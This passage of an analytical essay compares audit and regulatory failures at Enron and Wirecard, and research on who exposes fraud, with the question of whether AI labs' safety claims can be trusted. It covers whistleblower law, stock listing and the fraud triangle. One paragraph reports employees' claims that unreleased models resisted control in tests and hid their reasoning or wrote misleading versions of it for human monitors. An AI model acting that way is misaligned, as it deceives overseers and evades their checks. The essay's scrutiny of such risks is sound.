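Andersen was much more critical of Enron in private than it was to the board, though the fees don't prove that it sold its opinion. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, wrote that he could not see why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve Fastow's first partnership. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, agreed that it was a bad idea and made board approval a condition of Andersen's acceptance. In February 2001 fourteen Andersen partners discussed Fastow's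 conflict of interest and the size of the LJM deals, and decided to keep Enron as a client. A week later Duncan told Enron's audit committee that Andersen would give the accounts a clean opinion.

Andersen did give the directors some warning. At a meeting in February 1999, Duncan described several of Enron's accounting practices as high-risk and, according to a colleague's lawyer, said some were "pushing the limits". The audit committee's chairman remembered it differently, testifying that whenever the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the deals, "the usual expression was one of comfort". The two accounts are compatible, because an auditor can mark a practice as high-risk on a chart and still say it is comfortable with it. Directors who want reassurance will focus on the stated comfort rather than the risk rating.

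No member of the audit committee had ever telephoned Andersen about Enron outside an official meeting. The chairman told a senator that an auditor who admitted to being too close to management "would not last very long".

### The €1.9 billion that EY did not trace to a bank

Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies processed payments for its customers and paid it commission. It called this third-party acquiring. A trustee, it said, held much of the money for it in escrow accounts. The supposed balance grew to €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the group's total assets.

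The *Financial Times* later reported that, for the years 2016 to 2018, EY did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's cash whether the money was there. EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Martin Wambach, an auditor appointed as investigator by the German parliament's committee of inquiry, found that EY had missed signs of possible fraud and had accepted executives' spoken assurances on important points.

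Direct confirmation would have worked roughly as follows:

1. The auditor finds the bank's address independently and does not take it from the client or the trustee.
2. The auditor asks the bank to state which accounts exist, in whose name, what they hold, and whether anyone else has a claim on the money.
3. The bank replies straight to the auditor.

The accounts were supposed to be in the trustee's name, so the bank would have needed the trustee's permission to answer the auditor. That is an understandable reason for a delay, but a letter from the trustee is no substitute for the bank's answer. If the trustee refuses permission, the auditor has no good evidence that the cash exists and should say so in the audit opinion.

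Even direct confirmation can fail if the auditor reaches the wrong person. By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, and EY obtained documents that seemed to come from them. In June the banks' head offices examined the documents and said that they were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Both banks suspected their own employees. EY has called the affair an elaborate fraud by several parties in several countries, of a kind that even a thorough audit may not uncover. That defence has some merit for 2020, when somebody evidently set out to deceive the auditor, but it is much weaker for the years when EY had not asked the bank at all.

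EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that the €1.9 billion was missing, according to the *Fast track peer review report Wirecard* by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The company filed for insolvency three days later.

### What KPMG could not verify

Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, in October 2019 to examine allegations in the press. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) covers the third-party business, the escrow accounts and the company's lending, among other matters. KPMG's inquiry went further than EY's annual audits but ran into the same obstacle.

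KPMG received no bank confirmations or account statements for the escrow accounts because the trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard and "no longer responds to inquiries", according to the central passage of KPMG's report, as quoted by the law firm Schirp & Partner, a critic of EY. KPMG therefore could not trace the partners' payments into the accounts. It also could not establish that the underlying transactions had taken place, because the partners held the data and did not cooperate, according to the NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. Wirecard handed over some documents months late or not at all and repeatedly postponed interviews, as Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit* reported.

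KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed. On the morning KPMG's report was published, Wirecard (2020) told the stock market that "incriminating evidence for the public allegations of balance sheet forgery has not been identified". This was literally defensible but badly misleading, because KPMG had not seen the records that would have contained such evidence.

EY read a draft of KPMG's report the day before publication and warned Wirecard that KPMG appeared unable to account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed 'context' ahead of accounts scandal*. An examination can cover most of a company's offices, contracts and staff and still leave out the part that matters most. Investors seem to have understood this, because the shares fell by about a quarter on the day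 the report was published.

Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), issued five days later, still maintained that the third-party revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. It listed what KPMG had received, including contracts, invoices and balance confirmations from partners and trustees, but none of the listed documents came from a bank.

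### BaFin takes the company's side

In early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on suspected false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the share price dropped. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded on 18 February by banning new short positions in Wirecard (bets that its share price would fall) for two months. BaFin had never imposed such a ban to protect a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists, on suspicion of market manipulation. Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

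BaFin had some reason to suspect the short sellers. Some short sellers do spread false rumours, and Munich prosecutors had passed on a claim that people were trying to blackmail Wirecard, although that claim came from Wirecard itself. BaFin could have investigated the trading without taking a position on the company's accounts. Instead it banned short selling of Wirecard's shares, which many investors took as a sign that it trusted the company.

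BaFin also asked for an examination of Wirecard's accounts. German law at the time assigned such examinations first to a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, which had no powers to search offices or seize papers and put very few people on the case. The panel had still not finished 16 months later, when Wirecard reported the money missing. BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but treated the parent as a technology company. BaFin and the district government of Lower Bavaria each thought the other was responsible for policing the parent for money laundering. No authority looked at the whole group, and each could give a legal reason for not doing so.

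### Several checks on the same evidence

Enron and Wirecard each had many more checkers than Theranos, but many of them, like Theranos's investors, relied on the same evidence. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of catching a false claim. If they work independently, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they all judge the claim by the same forged letter, they catch it or miss it together, and the chance of a miss stays at 30%.

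Enron's auditor, Andersen, and its board each relied on the other. Andersen disliked Fastow's partnership but left the decision to the board, and the board approved it, taking comfort from Andersen. The directors also counted on Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to warn them of any problems with the memorandum that sought investors for Fastow's second partnership. The memorandum named two more Enron finance officers as principals, neither of whom had a waiver, and advertised their inside access to Enron's deals. One director, Robert Belfer, received it by post and threw it away unread. The SEC had not reviewed any of Enron's annual reports since 1997.

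Wirecard's supervisory board had no audit committee until 2019. Board members, the regulator BaFin and investors had EY's clean audit opinions to reassure them, but for the escrow money, EY based those opinions on documents from the trustee and Wirecard.

### Trials, sanctions and claims

Fastow and Kopper pleaded guilty to crimes at Enron. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

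Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is still awaiting a verdict after more than six years in pre-trial detention, according to ntv's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun bereut seinen Umgang mit Marsalek* (2026). He says that Jan Marsalek, a fellow executive who is now a fugitive, deceived him. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug* reported that in September the trial judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless. The court plans to announce its verdict on him and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

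Germany's audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 in 2023, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest organisations, and fined five of its auditors. The penalty looks small beside the damage. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion, which is close to Wirecard's highest stock-market value, so much of the loss was probably shareholders' paper wealth.

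Investors have also brought thousands of claims against EY. In February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Regional Court ruled that a collective test case could not decide the claims over EY's audit opinions. The ruling left open whether EY owes the investors anything. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported in November that some 50,000 shareholders will probably receive nothing.

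### What the reforms changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and several of its rules directly address problems seen at Enron. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, hires and oversees the auditor. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and management must assess the company's internal controls every year. Companies may not lend money to their executives, as Enron had done with its chairman, Kenneth Lay. He drew more than $77 million from a company credit line in a year and repaid it in Enron stock, which let him delay reporting what were effectively share sales.

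The Act also ended the American audit profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The Act's effect is hard to measure because it applied to nearly all listed companies at once, leaving few unaffected companies for comparison. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014 and found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. They also found that research had not settled whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs.

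The evidence on inspections is better because some countries let PCAOB inspectors visit local firms that audited US-listed companies, while others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in a 2016 study. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that auditors are more willing to deliver bad news when someone may check their work.

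Germany's reform took effect in July 2021. It ended the private panel's role in examining listed companies' accounts and gave BaFin sole charge, with powers to search and seize. Listed companies must now change their auditor after ten years at most and must have an audit committee. The law also tightened the limits on consulting by auditors, raised their liability for mistakes and restricted share trading by BaFin's staff, some of whom had traded in Wirecard. There is not yet comparable evidence on whether the reform has worked.

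Independence rules would have helped more at Enron than at Wirecard, where EY's main failure was to accept weak evidence. The PCAOB tightened its standard on such evidence in 2023, and for financial years ending from mid-June 2025, an auditor must confirm cash with the institution that holds it or inspect that institution's records directly.

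## Who exposes corporate deception, and could they do so at an AI lab?

Most of the people who exposed Theranos, FTX, Enron and Wirecard had no formal duty to check them. Many were employees, journalists or short sellers, and research on other frauds suggests that such people often expose them.

### Who finds fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed each large American corporate fraud. They started with shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2004, because law firms file such suits almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and excluded weak cases, including those that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, which left 216 cases. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who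 had exposed the fraud.

In about a third of the cases, the company revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the rest, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed 14.5%, financial analysts about 14%, and the press and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5% and the SEC 7%. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the press's share rose to 24% and the auditors' fell to 7%.

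Employees have an advantage in exposing fraud because they come across the evidence while doing their jobs. But of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost much of their role. Auditors also had reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a client lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way.

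Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where the government is a big customer, an employee who reports fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, although their data end only two years after the act passed.

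These numbers are small, with only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing in the sample. The study probably undercounts employees, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists it credits.

More recent figures also show the importance of insiders. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 2,402 cases from its members for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Tips uncovered 43% of them, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers another 21%. But 90% of the cases involved staff stealing or misusing an employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements, so the figures mostly describe how companies discover theft by their own staff. Frauds by owners and executives typically ran for 23 months before anyone found them, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

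### How much fraud nobody finds

Both studies cover only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After Enron failed, all of these companies had to find a new auditor, and the new auditors, the press and short sellers had good reason to examine them closely.

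Suppose that frauds dating from before Enron's fall then came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny caught every fraud, ordinary scrutiny catches one in three. The actual estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Dyck and colleagues combined this figure with the number of known cases to estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

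Either assumption could be wrong. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the share that normally stays hidden is even higher than two-thirds. If Andersen's clients cheated more than other companies, the estimate of hidden fraud is too high. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients cheated more. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because several of the measures count only misconduct that came to light, and a lax auditor's clients could cheat more without getting caught more. The estimated detection rate also ranges from 29% to 52%, depending on what counts as fraud. Nearly all such cases settle out of court, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud, without proof of intent.

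The 10% figure describes listed companies around the dot-com boom, and mostly what they told investors about money, so it isn't the chance that a particular AI lab is lying. The detection rate is more useful, because it shows that a clean record is weak evidence of honesty. If 10% of companies cheat and outsiders catch a third of those that do, then the chance that a company is cheating falls only from 10% to about 7% when it hasn't been caught.

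### How the four frauds came out

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, recent graduates working at Theranos, saw its devices fail quality checks and colleagues discard inconvenient results. Shultz wrote to Holmes in April 2014, got a scathing reply from Balwani, and resigned. His grandfather George Shultz, who sat on Theranos's board, believed Holmes. When the company suspected Tyler of talking to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs.

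Theranos's lawyers threatened to sue Cheung as well. In September 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, whose inspectors later found failings that put patients in immediate danger. Carreyrou's first article appeared that October, and the company's former laboratory director was a main source. Holmes had asked Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the newspaper and had invested $125 million in Theranos, to stop the story, but he refused.

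Outsiders were the first to expose problems at Enron. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which in September 2000 questioned how energy traders were booking profits they had not yet received. The short seller Jim Chanos read the article, studied Enron's published accounts and bet against its shares. When a *Fortune* reporter asked similar questions, Enron's chief executive called her unethical. Three executives flew to New York to change her editors' minds, and Kenneth Lay complained that her source stood to profit from a fall in the share price.

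Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, is much better known, but her warning stayed inside the company until after it went bankrupt. In August 2001 she wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She understood that Enron's own stock was propping up the Raptors. Lay passed her concerns to Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on some of the deals she questioned, and the firm saw no need for a fuller investigation. Enron also asked about the legal risks of firing her, and a lawyer replied that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

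Pav Gill was Wirecard's senior lawyer for Asia. In 2018 a colleague told him about suspected forged contracts in the Singapore office, and he opened an investigation. Headquarters then put Jan Marsalek in control of it, and Wirecard forced Gill out that autumn. He left with a large archive of emails, and his mother contacted journalists on his behalf. The archive reached the *Financial Times*, whose reporter Dan McCrum had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. Short sellers had published their own allegations in 2016. The newspaper faced BaFin's criminal complaint and claims that its reporters were colluding with short sellers. It hired an outside law firm, which found no evidence of collusion.

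Months before FTX collapsed, employees of its subsidiary LedgerX found the code that favoured Alameda, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported. One of them raised it with her superiors and later lost her job. The public learned nothing until CoinDesk obtained a private balance sheet listing Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets. CoinDesk had not found the code or the missing deposits, but its article set off the run on the exchange.

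Shultz, Watkins and Gill all went to their own management first, which is what most companies ask of staff. That works when a manager is hiding something from the company, but not when the company's leaders are responsible. The complaints that succeeded had documents or test results behind them and reached someone outside the company who could act on them.

### Can lab employees speak?

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to shares and was embarrassed by it.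 OpenAI dropped the terms, released former staff from them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. For several years, though, the silence of former staff had been poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

California's SB 53 has protected some lab employees since January 2026. It bars labs from adopting rules that stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations of the law (ZwillGen, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*, 2025). These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

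The definition of a covered employee is narrow. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis written shortly before the bill passed, the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher, who works on the main stage of building a model, might not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, although contractors do much of the hands-on work with models. For example, the 133 million unfiltered exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in August were with contractors.

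An older California law gives other employees some protection against retaliation for reporting illegal conduct. SB 53 makes some false statements about catastrophic risk unlawful, so the older law should protect an engineer who reported one to the state. An engineer who reported a serious danger that broke no rule could not count on that protection.

The remedies are modest too. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees, but SB 53 offers no share of any penalty, even though rewards are the incentive with the best evidence. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is due in January 2027, so it is too early to know how much anyone has used the law.

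In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. It would stop employers from using a contract to waive these rights. Like SB 53, it includes no reward for whistleblowers.

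### Coxon's resignation and the fears of those who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning models with human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

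Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Coxon was not exposing a deception. As Stanciuc points out, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the competitive pressure it was under, not fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone. Hubinger did not contradict Anthropic's published risk ratings either. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he cited the company's own risk report in saying that the risk from current models was low, and said he was worried about future systems, a caveat that many headlines left out.

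The exchange is still useful evidence about candour. A senior employee could say in public that his employer had no plan for its hardest problem, and the chief executive largely agreed with the critic. Nothing like that happened at Theranos. But a company can more easily tolerate a grim general opinion, especially one its leaders share, than a document showing that a particular statement was false. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an employee who produced such a document.

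Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a wider unease. The sources said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of those models had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

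OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The number of sources makes the Axios report hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance, though worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources' claims about tests are the most valuable part because tests leave records. Anthropic's risk reports cover models it uses only internally, so a model that repeatedly escaped control could be directly relevant to the company's published rating. But Axios did not name the models or describe the individual tests, and outsiders cannot tell whether the sources contradicted the labs' published claims or added detail to risks the labs had already admitted.

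### Shares, opinions and secrets

Lab employees can hold shares worth more than they could earn elsewhere in decades, and bad news about safety could make those shares worth less. How this affects their willingness to speak up is hard to measure. When Dyck and colleagues looked at companies where employees held unusually valuable stock options, they found no sign that the options made employees more likely to expose fraud. Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), and Kokotajlo had been ready to do the same at OpenAI. Their cases show that some people will give up their equity, but nobody can count the employees who decided not to. Amodei has worried that people are joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons (Mills 2026, *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*).

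Another difficulty is that many of the concerns are forecasts. Cheung could point to failed quality checks that an inspector could examine, but no inspector can confirm a 10% chance of extinction. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger", which a general fear about future models may not meet. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be most useful for claims about procedures and safeguards, where they might know that staff skipped a test, changed a result or left a filter off. An employee may be better informed than outsiders about how large the remaining risk is, but is still offering a judgement.

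Leaks can also do damage. An archive like Gill's, copied from an AI lab, might include ways around a safeguard, details of dangerous biology or information that helps someone steal a model. That is a good reason to send such material to a regulator with secure systems, but a weaker reason to keep the existence of a problem secret, since a journalist can report that a filter was off without explaining how to get past it. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and within the company, but not to the press, which exposed many of the largest frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

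### What a stock market listing changes

Theranos's shares did not trade on an exchange, so nobody could sell them short. Private AI labs also lack scrutiny from short sellers. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but Alphabet earns so much from advertising that a false claim about one model might barely move its share price.

Anthropic has now listed on Nasdaq, so short sellers can bet against it and analysts have reason to study it closely. Analysts found about as many frauds as short sellers did. Chanos was already looking for deception in the AI boom before the listing. He told an interviewer that fraud follows financial booms with a lag and that he expected more companies to exaggerate their technology (Rogelberg, 2025, *Forget the golden age of fraud*).

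However, short sellers will not look for every false safety claim. They make money when a share price falls, so they have much more reason to investigate a safeguard whose failure would drive away Anthropic's customers than a risk that would fall mainly on the public. They would also find few figures in a system card that they could check against one another, whereas Chanos could find contradictions in Enron's published accounts.

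Staff also have stronger legal protection at a listed company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is a fraud on shareholders, and its remedies include reinstatement and back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors, which partly fills the gap in SB 53. The Act's protection applies only if the safety claim may have misled investors. The SEC also pays whistleblowers, including those at private companies, 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

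Once employees can sell their shares on the market, usually after a waiting period of some months, they depend less on their employer's goodwill to cash out. But they can also see every day how much money bad news might cost them, and a listed company's lawyers have more reason to discourage frank public remarks. Hubinger posted his reply before Anthropic published its prospectus. State of AI noted at the time that if the prospectus played down the danger, a serving head of alignment research would already have publicly contradicted it.

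## Does the fraud triangle fit AI labs?

A fraud has usually been running for a while by the time an employee or a journalist exposes it, so auditors try to work out earlier where fraud is likely. Their standard guide is the fraud triangle, a theory that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have an opportunity and can find a rationalisation, an excuse they believe themselves. All three are easy to find at frontier AI labs, but also at honest companies.

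### Cressey's embezzlers

The theory comes from Donald Cressey, an American sociologist who studied people in prison for embezzlement and similar crimes. *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (Cressey, 1952) describes long, repeated interviews with about 125 prisoners in Illinois, California and Indiana. He included only people who had accepted a position of trust in good faith, which left out swindlers who had meant to steal from the start.

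Cressey wanted an explanation with no exceptions, so he rewrote his hypothesis whenever he met a case that didn't fit. The version in his book *Other People's Money* (1953) has three parts. The embezzler has a money problem that he feels he can't tell anyone about, such as a gambling debt. He sees that he could solve it in secret by abusing his position. And he finds a way to describe the act that lets him keep thinking of himself as trustworthy.

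Many of the prisoners had told themselves they were "borrowing". Those who believed they had never taken more than they could repay did not think of themselves as criminals. Some businessmen who had spent customers' deposits thought this was close to normal practice. Bankman-Fried's argument that FTX was solvent all along resembles both excuses.

Cressey also tested whether embezzlers learned their methods from other criminals, and found that they didn't need to, because they used the same skills their jobs required. One accountant said he had learned the techniques at school, where his teachers taught him how to detect embezzlement. Many of the prisoners thought they had got away with it because they were on good terms with the people who should have checked their work.

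### How the theory reached auditors

Cressey never used the term "fraud triangle", as Tickner and Button found in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* (2021). Later writers, especially the accounting scholar Steve Albrecht, popularised the term and widened the triangle's first element from a secret money problem to almost any pressure, including a sales target or a bonus.

There was some reason to widen Cressey's "secret problem" to any kind of pressure. Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated his study with 25 men in federal prison and found that about half mentioned no secret problem, although the evidence for rationalisation was strong. But almost everyone with a job is under some pressure, so the wider version is much harder to refute.

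American auditing standards adopted the three elements in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The current standard for listed companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, describes them as "generally" present when fraud occurs and warns that enough pressure can lead otherwise honest people to commit it. It also describes rationalisations that fit a company better than a gambler. Managers may see a misstatement as an aggressive but defensible reading of complicated rules, or as temporary, to be corrected when results improve. Auditors must respond to the risks they identify, for example with surprise cash counts. The revised international standard keeps the three elements and applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*.

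In 2004 David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson added a fourth element, capability, to the fraud triangle and called the result the "fraud diamond". They argued that many people with a motive and an opportunity could not commit a large fraud, because it requires the right job, a good understanding of the controls, confidence, and an ability to lie consistently and win over or bully colleagues. A clerk at Enron might have had the same money worries and excuses as Andrew Fastow, but only someone in Fastow's position could have set up the LJM partnerships. Other writers have since added arrogance, making a pentagon, and collusion, making a hexagon, as Moore and Pope recount in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises* (2026).

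### How well do the elements predict fraud?

Cressey interviewed only people who had been caught, so he could not learn from them how many others had the same debts, access and excuses but stayed honest, which is the number a forecaster needs most. He was modest about the practical value of his work. Moore and Pope quote him as writing in 1973 that only four pages of his book dealt with prevention and reoffending, and that as far as he knew nobody had used the ideas in those pages in a prevention programme.

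The fraud triangle does well in studies of known offences. *Testing the fraud triangle* (Homer, 2020) reviewed 33 empirical studies and found that 27 supported all three elements. But it is much easier to find pressure and opportunity after a fraud than to use them to predict one.

*Detecting and predicting financial statement fraud* (Skousen, Smith and Wright, 2009) came closer to a real test by comparing companies that had committed fraud with similar companies that had not. Five measures of pressure and two of opportunity were related to fraud, and together they helped to tell the two groups apart. Fraud was more likely at companies with fast-growing assets, a rising need for cash or reliance on outside finance. No measure of rationalisation was related to fraud, which is unsurprising because outsiders cannot observe an excuse and must infer it from indirect signs such as a change of auditor.

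Sorting a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest companies is also easier than finding fraud in the market, where it is less common. Suppose a model catches 65% of frauds and wrongly flags 28% of honest companies. If half the companies are frauds, about 70% of those it flags will be frauds. If only 10% are, which is roughly what Dyck and colleagues estimated for large listed companies, the figure falls to about 20%. A flagged company is then about twice as likely as average to be cheating, which is useful to an auditor deciding where to spend time, but about four out of five flagged companies are honest.

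The flag is even less useful for frontier labs. They all grow fast and need huge amounts of cash, and most depend on outside investors, so these signs can't distinguish an honest lab from a dishonest one.

Critics also object that the theory locates the cause of fraud in one person. *Challenges to the fraud triangle* (Lokanan, 2015) argues that anti-fraud training based on the triangle treats fraud as a failure of individual morality and neglects wider social and economic causes. *The construction of the risky individual and vigilant organization* (Morales, Gendron and Guénin-Paracini) traces how the triangle came to present individuals as the source of the risk. But falsifying a large company's accounts usually takes several people. *The Role of Power in Financial Statement Fraud Schemes* notes that researchers had suggested how one person gets drawn into such a fraud, but did not yet understand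 how groups do.

### Drifting into danger without lying

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can fail without anyone committing fraud. She studied the Challenger disaster of January 1986, in which rubber seals in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the launch schedule.

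Engineers first found hot-gas damage to a shuttle seal in 1981. The design allowed for none, but they studied the damage, decided enough margin remained, and kept flying. The shuttles came back safely, and the damage came to seem normal. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

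The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If a fault destroys an average of one flight in 25, there is still a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

Something similar could happen at an AI lab. Staff set a threshold for a dangerous capability, and a new model comes close to it. They study the result, conclude that the threshold was too crude, and rewrite it. They may be sincere, and the new threshold may well be better, so Anthropic's August changes to its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons are not by themselves evidence of drift. A series of changes that each happened to permit the next release would be more worrying, particularly if nobody had written down before testing what result would stop the release.

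Anthropic admitted in April that its mistakes showed less rigour than more capable models require. This is mildly reassuring because, in Vaughan's account, the danger grows when people stop seeing a deviation as one, and Anthropic's staff were still recording theirs as mistakes.

A company's culture can weaken its safety evidence even if no one decides to deceive. Winecoff (2024), in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, blames Enron's collapse partly on a culture that prized competition and risk-taking, as well as on individual fraudsters. She warns that if AI companies promote people only for work on products, staff will neglect risk management. The companies' safety tests would then be less thorough and their records incomplete.

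### Pressure

The labs are under commercial pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. A company in that position would find it hard to hold back a finished model.

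Even OpenAI's safety framework makes allowances for competition. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them.

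The labs answer that they have limited the influence of money. Anthropic cites its status as a public benefit corporation and its independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said that safety could slow them down. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is better evidence, because a lab that always gave in to commercial pressure would have found a reason to rate the model lower.

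### Opportunity

Labs mostly test their own models, so they hold the raw results. Few outsiders have the expertise to judge those results, and fewer have access to them.

Cressey's finding about skills applies closely to AI labs. A researcher who knows how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model also knows how to leave it hidden, and the log would look like that of an ordinary failed attempt. AI safety is also a small field in which testers and lab staff often know one another, and Cressey's prisoners had benefited from the same kind of familiarity.

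Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of a bioweapons test could help someone make a weapon, and nobody outside can test a model before the lab provides it. Labs have also reduced the opportunity for fraud by giving outsiders access. METR, for example, was able to publish its criticism of Anthropic's February report after seeing non-public material. Theranos never allowed comparable access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus also commits the company to having evaluators work inside it.

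### Rationalisation

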